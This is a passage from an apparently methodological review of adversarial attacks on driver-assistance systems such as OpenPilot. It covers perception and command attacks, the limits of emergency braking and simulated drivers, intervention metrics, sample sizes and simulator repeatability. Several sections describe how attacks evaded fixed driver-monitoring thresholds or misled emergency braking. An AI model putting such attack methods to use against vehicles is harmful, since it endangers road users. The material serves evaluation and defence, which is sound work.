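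Chen and colleagues count forward collisions and lane accidents, but not cases where the car is hit from behind. If their AEB had the same side effect, their table would not show it.

### Attacks on the camera image

*Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested an attack that alters OpenPilot's camera images while the car is moving. Chen and colleagues took the sizes of their distance errors from this work, and the two teams share members, so the studies are not independent. The main difference is that Zhou and colleagues had to fool the model in every run.

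The experiments used an older version of OpenPilot in CARLA. In four scenarios, the car was travelling at 60 mph and approached a slower vehicle from 75 metres away. An attack counted as successful only if it caused a collision, so the attack success rate is also a collision rate.

Without safety layers, the paper's main attack caused a collision in all 1,000 runs, and two weaker attacks caused collisions in 534 and 7 runs. With a simulated driver and command limits, the main attack still caused 826 collisions, but the weaker attacks caused none. The 53% collision rate measured without safety layers therefore did not predict how many collisions would remain once they were added.

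Zhou and colleagues also attacked OpenPilot's commands directly, which leaves the camera image intact. All the results below include the driver and command limits.

| What the attack alters | AEB | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Camera image | Off | 82.6% |
| Camera image | On, using the altered image | 82.6% |
| Camera image | On, using a separate camera | 48.7% |
| Commands | Off | 81.9% |
| Commands | On, using OpenPilot's camera | 20.3% |
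| Commands, copied from runs with the camera attack | On, using OpenPilot's camera | 34.5% |

For the last row, the researchers recorded the commands that OpenPilot issued during the camera attack, then replayed them with a correct camera image. The car received the same harmful commands, but the AEB could now measure the gap, and the collision rate fell from 82.6% to 34.5%. Much of the camera attack's harm therefore came from misleading the AEB as well as the cruise control.

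The 48.7% collision rate with a separate camera is harder to explain. Zhou and colleagues say the AEB reacted too late because the attack changed the car's speed gradually. But behind a car going 35 mph, their formula triggers full braking at a gap of 31 metres, and a car braking at 8 metres per second squared would need only about 8 metres to match the lead car's speed. The separate camera may have misjudged the distance, or the AEB may have released the brakes too early.

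Combining sensors differs from giving the AEB a separate one because a false reading still affects the combined estimate. Zhou and colleagues found that combining radar and camera readings didn't prevent collisions. If the camera falsely reads 56 metres and the radar correctly reads 18 metres, their equal average is 37 metres, still about twice the true gap.

The results also depend heavily on how observant the simulated driver is. In this study, the driver watches the camera image on OpenPilot's display and intervenes if it looks altered. With AEB off, the main attack caused collisions in 82.6% of runs when the driver noticed average changes of 1.5% or more. The collision rate fell to 20.4% with a threshold of 1% and to zero with 0.5%. A driver looking through the windscreen would not see the altered image, but would see the car ahead getting closer.

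The team also tried the attack on a real Lexus running OpenPilot. For safety, the vehicle ahead was a frame of plastic pipes with a photograph of a car's rear, carried by two small robots. The Lexus followed the frame safely without the attack but hit it under attack, even though emergency braking activated. The warning came only 1.5–2.2 seconds before impact. This shows that the attack can work outside a simulator. It is weaker evidence about emergency braking, because plastic pipes reflect radar poorly and a system that used radar might not have treated the frame as a car.

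### After the driver takes over

A driver who prevents one hazard can create another. *Strategic Safety-Critical Attacks Against an Advanced Driver Assistance System* (2022), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, tested attacks that altered OpenPilot's commands in CARLA, with a simulated driver but no automatic emergency braking. When the attack made the car accelerate as hard as OpenPilot allows, the driver prevented 200 hazards in 240 runs, or 83.3%. But the driver's braking led to new hazards in 160 runs, such as stopping in the lane and risking being hit from behind. Hazardous runs fell only from about 240 to 200, and accidents from about 240 to 120.

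The driver prevented none of the hazards from attacks on steering alone. These hazards developed in 1.1 to 1.6 seconds on average, and the driver took 2.5 seconds to react. In the later study by Chen and colleagues, a driver with the same reaction time prevented 48% of accidents from false curvature, probably because that attack moved the car sideways more slowly.

When the attack kept its commands within OpenPilot's normal limits, 1,201 of 1,440 runs became hazardous and the simulated driver prevented only one hazard. This driver notices acceleration, braking or steering only when it passes a fixed threshold, and the attack stayed below those thresholds. An attacker can therefore evade a known set of rules, but a real driver might still notice the car speeding up toward the one in front.

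Real takeovers suggest that a fixed reaction time is a poor model of human drivers. In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) collected 16,446 clips of drivers taking over from driver-assistance systems on ordinary roads, with no attacks. They cite earlier research in which non-urgent takeovers took from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds, and evidence that drivers brake in response to how quickly the vehicle ahead appears to grow, rather than after a fixed delay. Such a driver could respond to an attack without a warning from the car, but might respond late if the gap closed slowly.

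The danger often increased after the driver took over. In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the assistance system switched off. In 78.5% of them, the shortest time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before. When the driver braked, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off.

An attack study can't count a takeover as a prevented accident until the car is clear of the vehicle ahead, so the run needs to continue until then. The study should also log the driver's first movement separately from the moment the system switches off. Wang and Zhou found that in 65.6% of takeovers that involved braking or steering, drivers had begun to intervene before the system switched off, so timing only the switch-off would make many drivers look slower than they were.

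## What intervention counts show and what interventions cost

An intervention occurs when a safety layer or a human changes the command the agent would have sent. Collision counts show how an attacked drive ended, but not how often interventions occurred. Interventions are easy to count if the simulator logs the command before and after each layer, but the count is harder to interpret, because a layer that prevented many crashes can have the same count as one that repeatedly braked when there was no danger.

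### Five measures

Suppose a car drives one kilometre in 100 seconds. At one point the agent commands no braking, but AEB brakes at 4 metres per second squared for 2 seconds, starting 3 seconds before the car would have hit another vehicle.

| Measure | Definition | This drive |
|---|---|---|
| Share of runs with an intervention | Runs with at least one intervention, divided by all runs | Counts as one run |
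| Interventions per kilometre | Number of interventions divided by distance driven | 1 |
| Time under override | Share of the run in which a layer's command replaces the agent's | 2% |
| Size of the command change | Difference between the agent's command and the one that reaches the car | 4 m/s² |
| Warning time | Time from the start of the intervention to the moment the harm would have occurred | 3 s |

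A slight correction and an emergency stop each count as one intervention, so a report should give the size and duration of interventions alongside the count. For braking, multiplying the deceleration by its duration gives the speed that the safety layer removed, which is 8 metres per second here. Steering changes need a separate figure.

A stall can distort the percentage of time under override. If a shield overrides the agent for 2 seconds of a 100-second drive, then holds the car still for another 100 seconds, the figure rises from 2% to 51%, so it's better to report moving and stationary time separately.

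Warning time is the hardest to measure because it depends on a crash that may not have happened. Chen and colleagues report an average "mitigation time" for each layer but don't define it. If they mean warning time, the 0.05 seconds they report for AEB on corrupted data under the mixed attack is hard to believe. A car at 50 mph covers about a metre in that time, yet this AEB prevented about a quarter of the accidents. The value may be a misprint, or the term may mean something else.

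### Counting an override that flickers

An AEB that works from a false distance may brake and release repeatedly. Suppose it brakes ten times for 0.1 seconds each, with 0.1-second releases in between. The log records ten activations in 1.9 seconds, but a passenger would probably describe one rough braking manoeuvre. On a one-kilometre route, the rate is either 10 interventions per kilometre or 1, depending on whether each activation is counted separately.

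No standard rule seems to exist for when to count separate activations as one intervention. A reasonable one would be to merge two activations of the same layer if less than a second separates them, and to report the number of activations, the number of merged interventions and the total braking time (1 second in this example). The researcher should also repeat the count with a shorter and a longer maximum gap. If the maximum gap is too long, braking for a pedestrian and then for a car three seconds later would count as one intervention.

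Another solution is to start and end an override on different conditions. The learned backup controller that Chen and colleagues tested works this way. At each step, it compares its own command with OpenPilot's and updates a running total S:

S = max(0, previous S + difference − b)

Here b is an allowance for ordinary disagreement. The backup takes over when S exceeds a threshold τ (tau) and hands control back only when the difference falls below b, at which point S returns to zero.

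For example, let b be 0.1 and τ be 0.5. If the commands differ by 0.3 at every step, S rises to 0.2, 0.4 and then 0.6, so the backup takes over at the third step. It then stays in control even if the difference drops to 0.15. A researcher could apply the same rule to a log from any layer just to count interventions. This count would leave out brief changes, so the total time under override should still include them.

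### Why a count alone is ambiguous

The AEB trigger rates in the OpenPilot experiment show that a low intervention count can be misleading. The table gives the share of attacked runs in which AEB acted.

| AEB setup | False distance | False curvature | Mixed attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, own sensor | 100% | 48.83% | 43.33% |
| Alone, corrupted data | 19.17% | 40.83% | 25.83% |
| With driver and command limits, own sensor | 83.33% | 42.50% | 41.67% |
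| With driver and command limits, corrupted data | 20.00% | 43.64% | 12.50% |

Under the false-distance attack, AEB with its own sensor triggered in all 120 runs, and none ended in an accident. AEB that used the corrupted data triggered in only 23 runs, and the other 97 ended in accidents. Its trigger rate was low because it couldn't detect the danger. A harmless attack could produce the same low rate, so the trigger rate alone doesn't show how severe an attack was.

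A high intervention rate is ambiguous too. An attack that made AEB brake on an empty road could trigger it in every run without causing an accident, and the attacker's goal might be that unnecessary braking.

A layer's intervention count also depends on which other layers are active. With the driver and command limits active, AEB with its own sensor acted in 100 of the 120 runs instead of all 120, and there were still no accidents. In the other 20, the driver probably braked early enough that AEB wasn't needed. The driver braked in 112 runs, so both acted in at least 92. Adding the two counts would give 212 interventions in 120 runs and overstate how disruptive the attack was.

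The driver braked far less often when AEB used corrupted data (42.50% of runs), probably because the false distance delayed or suppressed the collision warning.

Intervention counts can also vary a lot while safety hardly changes. Under the mixed attack, with the driver and command limits active, the driver steered in 72.50% of runs when AEB used corrupted data and in 12.50% when AEB had its own sensor. The two setups prevented almost the same share of accidents.

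AEB can also act without preventing the accident. Under false curvature, AEB with its own sensor acted in 48.83% of runs but prevented 40.83% of accidents. The first figure doesn't correspond to a whole number of runs out of 120 and may be a misprint for 48.33%, or 58 runs. If so, at least nine runs ended in a lane accident despite the braking.

Chen and colleagues give no trigger rates for runs without an attack, but they are probably not zero. In the scenario where the vehicle ahead brakes to a stop, the shortest time to collision without an attack was 0.85 seconds. At that value, under the thresholds given earlier, AEB would brake at any speed above 3.2 metres per second. Researchers need to subtract these ordinary interventions before attributing the rest to the attack.

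### Needed, unneeded and missed interventions

A more informative count would compare each run with a replay that has the same attack, route, traffic and seed but no safety layer. The following definitions are a proposal:

- An intervention is **needed** if the replay ends in harm.
- An intervention is **unneeded** if the replay ends without harm.
- An intervention is **missed** if the layer does nothing and the car comes to harm.

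In the earlier invented example, the attack caused 90 collisions in 200 runs with the layer off and 14 with it on. Suppose the layer intervened in 150 of its 200 runs, and the replays gave these results:

| | Collision in the replay | No collision in the replay |
|---|---|---|
| Layer intervened | 84 (needed) | 66 (unneeded) |
| Layer did not intervene | 6 (missed) | 44 |

The layer intervened in 75% of runs, but only 56% of those runs needed it. Of the 14 remaining collisions, the layer missed 6 and acted in the other 8 without preventing them. Better detection might prevent the first 6, while the other 8 might need earlier or harder braking.

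Pairing the runs also helps to explain stalls. The layer in this example raised the number of failed routes from 40 to 92. The totals alone don't show whether a stall replaced a crash, which is a good result, or a completed journey, which is a drawback of the layer.

Traffic can diverge even with the same seed, so one replay shows only one possible outcome. Ten replays would support a result such as "seven of ten replays ended in a collision". Each replay also has to be a new closed-loop run, not a playback of the recorded images.

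If a run contains five interventions, replaying it with the layer off throughout can only show whether the car needed at least one of them. To judge a single intervention, the researcher would have to save the simulator's state just before it, block that intervention and continue from there. How long the simulation continues matters, because braking may only postpone a crash.

An intervention also counts as unneeded if the car in the replay passes a pedestrian with 10 centimetres to spare, although most people would want the car to brake. Recording the smallest gap in each replay would distinguish these interventions from braking on an empty road.

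The result also depends on which other layers stay on. Under the false-distance attack, 54 of the 120 OpenPilot runs with the driver and command limits had no accident. When AEB with its own sensor was added, it acted in 100 runs. If the two sets of runs matched one to one, at least 34 of AEB's interventions would count as unneeded because the driver would have prevented the accident anyway. AEB is still useful, since a real driver might have been looking elsewhere.

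An intervention can matter even if a full rerun without it gives a similar score. When *Comfortably Stuck* removed the steering replacement from Bench2Drive's controller, VAD's driving score barely changed. The replacement may have made no difference to VAD, or its helpful and harmful effects may have cancelled out.

### What needless braking costs

The danger of an unneeded intervention depends heavily on how long it lasts. Suppose a car travelling at 50 mph brakes at 8 m/s² on a clear road, and the driver behind reacts after 1.5 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s². If the first car brakes for half a second and then holds its speed, the gap shrinks by about 6 metres. If it brakes to a stop, the driver behind needs a gap of about 44 metres to avoid a collision. A driver following at 20 metres would therefore avoid a collision in the first case but not in the second, although each counts as one intervention.

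Rear-end collisions caused by interventions are therefore worth counting directly. The AlpaSim experiment with camera-based AEB did this and found that more cars were hit from behind. A simulation will undercount these collisions if the vehicles behind always react immediately.

The agent may also brake hard without an attack. In one of the attack-free runs by Chen and colleagues, OpenPilot slowed from 21.7 to 9.6 metres per second in 4.7 seconds as it approached a slower vehicle. They warn that such braking could cause rear-end collisions in heavy traffic. Counts of hard braking under attack therefore need an attack-free baseline too.

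False braking also happens on real roads without an attacker. Land Line's *NHTSA*, an article about emergency braking rules, describes a US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) investigation into certain Freightliner trucks. The agency had 18 complaints of automatic braking with no obstacle in the road, and some trucks came to a complete stop in a traffic lane. Truckers have also reported false braking triggered by overpass shadows or by guardrails on bends. These complaints don't show how common the problem is, because the article doesn't give the distance the trucks drove.

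### Planners that stop too easily

A car can also stall because its rules are too cautious. In *Too Afraid to Drive*, Wan, Shen and colleagues (2022) tested three planners from Apollo and Autoware, two open-source driving systems. These planners, which are hand-coded rather than learned, decide when to drive on, stop or change lanes. The researchers looked for cases where an attacker could make the car give up a normal manoeuvre by using only everyday objects or road users that weren't in the car's way.

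All three planners had such flaws, nine in total. Eight could keep the car from reaching its destination, seven of them by making it stop permanently. The ninth could cause an emergency stop. Wan and colleagues attribute eight of the nine to overcautious settings or logic and think the other is probably a programming error.

The researchers wrote down conditions, based on ordinary driving norms, under which the planner should have continued, and counted stops under those conditions as overcautious. Stopping for an object blocking the lane didn't count, because that is correct. Studies of safety layers could use the same method to identify unneeded stops without a replay. The result depends on whether the conditions are right, though the researchers checked their findings by hand and found no false alarms.

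Better sensors wouldn't necessarily prevent these stops. In one test, the researchers drove a real car by hand past objects beside a marked lane, then ran Autoware on the recorded data. In every frame, the software detected the objects correctly, but the planner still decided to stop. The fault was clearly in the planner, though the car never acted on its decisions because the test was open-loop. A shield with perfect data could have the same weakness if its safety margins were too wide.

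Narrower margins could cause collisions instead. Wan and colleagues suggest adjusting the margin to the car's speed, since a slow car needs less room, but they leave the design to future work. An attack study could run the same shield with several margins and plot collisions against stalled journeys to show how many more journeys stall for each collision prevented.

Stalled cars affect other people too. Wan and colleagues describe a video of a Waymo taxi that got stuck near traffic cones that weren't blocking its way. Other vehicles had to use the oncoming lane to pass it. The car called for remote help twice, which made matters worse, and a roadside team eventually had to come. The delay lasted more than ten minutes. There was no known attack, and the cause is uncertain. A study should therefore also log how long a stalled car blocked traffic, how many vehicles it delayed and whether they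 had to enter the oncoming lane.

### False-activation tests in official rules

Regulators already test emergency braking for false alarms. The US standard, *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* (eCFR), has two such tests, both at 80 km/h. In one, the car approaches a steel plate like those used to cover roadworks. In the other, it drives between two stationary cars 4.5 metres apart. Testers run each test with and without a driver pressing the brake.

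The car fails if AEB adds 0.25 g or more (about 2.5 metres per second squared) to the peak deceleration that the driver's braking would produce. The result therefore depends on the size of the intervention. An AEB that braked needlessly at 2 metres per second squared would pass the standard, but a simple count would include the intervention.

Both tests take place in daylight on a dry road, with clean sensors and no attacker, so a pass is little evidence of resistance to attack. But they would make good baseline runs for an attack study. Repeating them with an attack active would show whether the attack makes the automatic emergency braking (AEB) system brake for harmless objects.

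The standard applies to most new cars built from September 2029. FenderBender's *Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate Extended by Two Years* reports that NHTSA has proposed moving the date to September 2031. Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031* reports that the carmakers' trade group argues the current standard would make cars drive unpredictably and erratically. The argument has some logic, because an AEB that must avoid collisions at higher speeds has to brake from further away, where its sensors may be less reliable. However, the group is not a neutral source, because it is suing to block the rule.

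The introduction to UN Regulation 152, in a copy on MarkLines, warns against false braking so frequent that drivers switch the AEB off. An attacker who caused enough false alarms might therefore get drivers to disable the AEB without having to defeat it. The US standard reduces this risk by forbidding an off switch in most cases, but the driver then has to put up with the false alarms.

The UN regulation has its own false-reaction tests. According to a 2019 Japanese proposal on GlobalAutoRegs, the regulation's drafters took them from a rule for heavy vehicles on highways without checking that they suited cars in cities. False activation was still under discussion in September 2025, when France submitted a paper on it.

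### When standing still counts as comfort

Harsh interventions are unpleasant for passengers, but Bench2Drive's comfort score is unsuitable for measuring this effect. The benchmark divides a drive into one-second segments and checks six measures of motion, including acceleration, jerk (how quickly acceleration changes) and how fast the car turns. A segment is comfortable only if all six stay within their limits, and the score is the share of comfortable segments. A stationary car meets every limit, so each second it spends stopped adds a comfortable segment and can raise the score.

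Errors in the code make this worse. *Comfortably Stuck* found that the code assumes 10 measurements per second when CARLA records 20, which doubles the calculated jerk. The code also compares turning rates in degrees with limits in radians, which makes the rates about 57 times too large. Moving cars therefore fail almost every segment.

Across eight driving models, the comfort score correlated strongly with the share of time the car stood still (r = 0.97). VAD and UniAD, the two models with the highest comfort scores, were stationary 48% and 46% of the time and had the lowest driving scores. Correcting the code reduced the correlation only to 0.66, because waiting still earned points. Dividing each route into 100 sections of equal length, so that a stationary car earned nothing, reduced it to 0.06.

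The researchers note that this drop doesn't prove the new score measures comfort well, since they designed it to ignore waiting. As a separate check, they compared comfort with speed relative to other traffic, expecting faster driving to be less comfortable. The correlation was −0.69 with the new score and −0.41 with the original. The stronger correlation is encouraging, but eight models are too few to be conclusive.

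*Comfortably Stuck* didn't test attacks or shields, but the same flaw would affect such tests. Suppose a clean drive lasts 40 seconds and 4 of its 40 one-second segments count as comfortable, for a score of 10%. Under attack, the car drives for 20 seconds with 2 comfortable segments, and then its shield holds it still for a minute, which adds 60 more. Its score is 62 out of 80, or 78%. Under the original score, the attack would appear to make the drive much more comfortable, even though it stranded the passenger.

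The distance-based score would remove this reward but wouldn't penalise the stall, because sections the car never reaches don't count. A car that drove smoothly for 10% of its route and then stopped permanently could score 100%, so the comfort score needs to be reported with route completion and stationary time.

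## How many runs are needed and how far simulated results carry

Many attack studies run each condition 50 to 200 times, and some run it once. Chance can change a measured rate a lot in samples this small, and simulators add their own variation. Even a precise rate applies only to the attack, simulator and safety layer tested.

### What small samples can show

A test with no accidents doesn't show that the true accident rate is zero. If each run has a probability p of ending in an accident and the runs are independent, the chance of n runs without an accident is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives an upper limit for p:

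p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 / n

No accidents occurred in 120 runs of the false-distance attack by Chen and colleagues when emergency braking had its own sensor. If those runs were independent, the true accident rate could still be as high as 2.5%.

For other counts, researchers usually give a 95% interval, calculated by a method that captures the true value in about 95% of repeated experiments. The table gives one-sided limits for 0 of 120 and 3 of 3. For the other results, it gives Wilson intervals, which suit small samples.

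| Result | Count | Compatible true values |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents with AEB on its own sensor, false distance | 0 of 120 | 0–2.5% |
| Successful path attacks on Alpamayo 1 in closed loop | 36 of 50 | 58–83% |
| Stopping pattern against TCP | 3 of 3 | 37–100% |
| Residual collisions in the invented four-arm example | 14 of 200 attacked, 2 of 200 clean | 2–10 percentage points |

The true success rate behind the 72% that Teymoorianfard and colleagues report could therefore be anywhere from just over half to more than four-fifths. In the invented example, 200 runs per arm are enough to show that some residual harm exists, but the largest plausible estimate of its size is five times the smallest.

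Small differences between rare events need far more runs. To tell a rate p₁ from a rate p₂, each arm needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% chance of a false alarm when the two rates are equal. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. The required n is about 2,300 for collision rates of 1% and 2%, but only about 160 for rates of 1% and 7%.

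*Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025) reports that its CARLA scenarios took about 13 minutes each. At that speed, 2,300 runs in each of the four arms would take one machine 83 days. That running time probably explains why few attack studies can provide evidence about rare collisions.

### Matched seeds

Researchers can often get more out of the same number of runs by pairing them. They run each route and random seed once without the attack and once with it, then look at the pairs with different outcomes. Suppose 30 of 100 clean runs and 40 of 100 attacked runs end in a collision, in these combinations:

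| | Clean run crashes | Clean run doesn't crash |
|---|---|---|
| **Attacked run crashes** | 30 | 10 |
| **Attacked run doesn't crash** | 0 | 60 |

A test that ignores the pairing compares 30% with 40% and gives a p-value of 0.14, so chance could easily explain the difference. McNemar's test uses only the ten pairs whose outcomes differ. If the attack had no effect, each of these pairs would be equally likely to differ in either direction. All ten differed in the same direction, which gives a p-value of 0.002.

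This gain depends on the simulator reproducing the same drive from the same seed. If the two runs in each pair were independent, the totals would still be 40 crashes under attack and 30 in the clean runs, but about 28 pairs would have a crash only under attack and 18 only in the clean run. McNemar's test would then give a p-value of about 0.18, so pairing would have gained nothing.

Researchers also need to check that both runs in a pair have the same amount of traffic. *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* points out that CARLA doesn't record how many of the requested vehicles and pedestrians it actually placed. One run could therefore have a busier road than the other without the results showing it. Counting the road users at the start of each run would reveal the difference.

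### Ten repeats are not ten scenarios

The limit of 2.5% for the OpenPilot experiment assumes 120 independent runs, but the experiment had 12 combinations of scenario and starting distance, each repeated ten times. If the repeats are very similar, the tenth adds little to the first. A common approximation for the number of independent runs that the data are worth is

effective runs = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

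Here m is the number of repeats per combination and r is the correlation between repeats, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). If r = 1, the 120 runs provide only as much information as 12 independent runs, and the upper limit on the accident rate rises from 2.5% to 22%.

The clean runs give some idea of r. Chen and colleagues say the ten accidents in the sudden-stop scenario happened particularly when the vehicle ahead braked on a curve, and the starting distance may determine where on the road it brakes. If all ten accidents came from one starting distance, r is about 0.83. The 120 runs would then give as much information as about 14 independent runs, with an upper limit of 19%. If the accidents were split evenly between the two distances, r is about 0.32 and the limit is about 10%. Both estimates assume that repeats resemble each other as much under attack with AEB on as in clean driving.

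The repeats weren't completely identical, since two other scenarios had exactly one accident in 20 clean runs. A few repeats of each scenario help measure this variation, but after that, a new scenario usually adds more information than another repeat. Even with more scenarios, the interval applies only to scenarios like those tested, and Chen and colleagues chose theirs because they were dangerous.

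### How repeatable simulators are

Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin point out in *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems* that simulation-based testing generally assumes the same test will give the same result every time. A test that passes on one run and fails on the next, with nothing changed, is called flaky.

Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues (2021) measured repeatability in CARLA in *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification*. They ran six simple tests 1,000 times each without a learned driving model; vehicles and pedestrians followed fixed paths. They logged each road user's position ten times a second and calculated how much it varied between repeats. The table shows the largest standard deviation for any road user at any moment.

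| Test | All data | Load up to 75%, data after collisions removed |
|---|---|---|
| Two vehicles, no collision | 3 cm | 0.7 cm |
| Two vehicles collide | 31 cm | 0.98 cm |
| Two vehicles and a pedestrian, no collision | 7 cm | 0.05 cm |
| Vehicle hits pedestrian | 59 cm | Practically zero |
| Two pedestrians, with or without a collision | Practically zero | Practically zero |

"Load" is the share of the computer's processor and graphics card in use. The researchers raised it artificially to as much as 95%. In tests without a collision, positions varied by more than the 1-centimetre tolerance only when load was above 75%. In tests where a vehicle hit something, positions after the impact varied by more than 1 centimetre at every load.

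Large deviations can also be rare. In an early trial, 997 of 1,000 repeats were almost identical and three differed by more than 10 centimetres. At that rate, a researcher who ran 100 repeats would have a 74% chance of seeing no large deviation.

These results suggest several settings for attack studies:

- Run CARLA in synchronous mode, in which the simulator waits for the agent, with a fixed time step. Chance and colleagues used 0.05 seconds.
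- Fix the random seeds, weather, lighting and pedestrian navigation map, and use the same software and hardware for every arm.
- Keep the load at 75% or less. A large driving model on the same graphics card could push it higher, and so could running several simulations at once to save time.
- Treat data from after the first collision as unreliable. The count of first collisions is much more repeatable than a driving score that includes later infractions.

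Chance and colleagues tried the game engine's options for more deterministic behaviour, but none reduced the variation significantly. They used an older version of CARLA on one computer, so the 75% limit may not hold elsewhere. They recommend that researchers measure the variation on their own systems.

A learned agent in closed loop can turn small differences into large ones. If the car is a centimetre further left in one run, the camera image changes slightly, and a model close to a decision boundary may brake in one run and not in the other. The model may also be random by design. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) distinguishes randomness in the algorithm from variability in the system that runs it. Keeping the simulator's settings fixed removes only the variability in the system.

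Estimates of how many driving tests are flaky vary widely. *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026) cites a study in which a third of CARLA scenarios were potentially flaky. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) found that 1% to 5% of tests were flaky, depending on the definition of a failed test, and discarded them.

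In an attack study, it's better to repeat scenarios that sometimes end in a crash without an attack more often than to discard them. Even a weak attack could make a crash much more likely in these scenarios, so removing them could hide harm. Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, investigated whether machine learning can identify flaky tests with fewer reruns, which would help researchers decide which scenarios to repeat.

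Another check is to repeat the test in a second simulator. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) argues that results are more reliable where two simulators agree. This seems reasonable for driving without an attack, but two simulators can share a weakness, such as rendering the light on a printed pattern unrealistically.

### Sampling rare events

Some dangers are too rare to appear in a few hundred ordinary runs. Abeysirigoonawardena, Xie and colleagues, in *Generating Transferable Adversarial Simulation Scenarios for Self-Driving via Neural Rendering*, cite an estimate that certifying a self-driving system on real roads would take hundreds of millions of miles. A simulator can make rare events happen more often, but the researcher then has to correct the rate. This method is called importance sampling. Each run gets a weight:

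weight = probability of the situation on the road / probability of the situation in the test

estimated rate = sum of the weights of the runs with a collision / number of runs

For example, suppose the vehicle ahead brakes hard in 1 of every 1,000 encounters on the road, and a researcher makes it brake hard in half of 200 attacked runs. The results are invented:

| Situation | Runs | Collisions | Weight per run |
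|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle ahead brakes hard | 100 | 20 | 0.001 / 0.5 = 0.002 |
| Ordinary driving | 100 | 1 | 0.999 / 0.5 = 1.998 |

The uncorrected collision rate is 21 in 200, or 10.5%. The weighted estimate is (20 × 0.002 + 1 × 1.998) / 200, or about 1%.

Nearly all of this estimate comes from the single collision in ordinary driving. Without that collision, the estimate would be 0.02%, about 50 times lower. Oversampling hard braking measures the danger during hard braking well (20% here), but it barely improves the estimate of the overall rate if most of the uncertainty comes from other situations. Researchers should report the rate for each situation along with the weighted total, and use the same sampling and weights for clean and attacked runs.

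The correction also needs known probabilities. A search that keeps looking for worse scenarios until it finds a crash doesn't provide them, so the share of its runs that end in a crash doesn't estimate how often crashes happen. Researchers can weight traffic and weather by how often they occur, but an attacker chooses when and where to act, so the result is the rate of harm given that an attack takes place.

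### Three ways to introduce an attack

Researchers can place an attack in the simulated scene, add it to the camera image, or change the model's output directly. These methods test different parts of the chain from attack to harm.

| Method | Example | What it includes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rendered in the scene | Wong and colleagues | Distance, viewing angle, and objects that block the view | Real printing, light and camera behaviour |
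| Added to the image | *AD²* | The model's response to an exact change in its input | Whether a physical cause could produce that change |
| Injected at the model's output | Chen and colleagues | The response of the controller, safety layers and driver | Whether, and for how long, an attack would fool the model |

Rendering is usually the most realistic of the three, but researchers may still simplify it. Wong and colleagues found that CARLA's daylight bleached the colours of their patterns, so they switched off lighting effects on them, which made the patterns look more like lit screens than printed sheets. Their stopping attack might be less reliable with a real print in changing light.

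An image-level attack is realistic if the attacker controls the image, for example through malicious software in the car. It is less realistic as a stand-in for a printed pattern, which has to look right from every distance. If the agent has several sensors, a physical object might affect two cameras and a lidar, whereas a change to one image leaves the other inputs intact. An image-level attack may therefore make a safety layer with a separate camera look more effective than it is.

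Injecting the dangerous error at the model's output tests a safety layer in the fewest runs, because every run contains the error. For the same reason, it can exaggerate the accident rate of a real pattern. If a pattern misled the model in 30% of drives and all of those drives ended in accidents, the attack would cause accidents in 30% of drives, but injection would show a rate of 100%.

Injection can still reveal faults in the agent itself. In the OpenPilot experiment, the false distance brought the car very close to the vehicle ahead. At about 2 metres, the model stopped detecting that vehicle, and the car accelerated into it. With a model that detected vehicles better at close range, the car might have hit it more slowly or not at all.

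### From simulation to a physical car

Abeysirigoonawardena and colleagues tested how well attacks transfer from a copy of a road scene to the original. They built the copy from photographs using neural rendering, designed patterned objects in it, and then moved the patterns to the original scene. The original was a CARLA junction in three tests and an indoor track with a small remote-controlled car in the other two. The table shows the distance from the lane centre, added up over each drive and then averaged. The CARLA and physical figures are on different scales.

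| Original scene | No attack | Attack in the copy | Attack in the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, straight on | 1,166 | 2,347 | 1,702 |
| CARLA, right turn | 1,315 | 4,105 | 2,101 |
| CARLA, left turn | 1,448 | 4,125 | 2,240 |
| Small car, pattern added to its camera feed | 48 | 157 | 248 |
| Small car, pattern shown on a monitor | 48 | 157 | 76 |

The attack caused only 28–45% as much extra error in CARLA as it had in the copy. The researchers think this was probably because the copy was visually imperfect.

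In the two tests on the small car, the attack's effect depended heavily on how it was introduced. Adding the pattern to the camera feed raised the error by 200, but showing it on a physical monitor raised it by only 28. The researchers suspect that the monitor changed the pattern's appearance. An image-level test alone would have greatly overstated the physical attack's average effect on this car.

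The monitor result is also very uncertain. Its standard deviation is 48. If it comes from five runs, as the description of the experiment suggests, the 95% interval is about 16 to 136, which includes the value measured without an attack, also 48. But the car sometimes left the track under attack, which never happened with random patterns. A few bad drives among many normal ones can be a serious danger even if the average barely changes.

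Cornelius, Martin and colleagues (2019), in *Towards the Realistic Evaluation of Evasion Attacks using CARLA*, tested the opposite direction by moving a physical attack into a simulator. Their printed T-shirt made an object detector classify its wearer as a bird. The same pattern still worked on a CARLA pedestrian, but only from a limited set of camera positions and angles. A pattern designed in CARLA worked from further away. An attack's success or failure in a simulator may therefore not carry over to the road.

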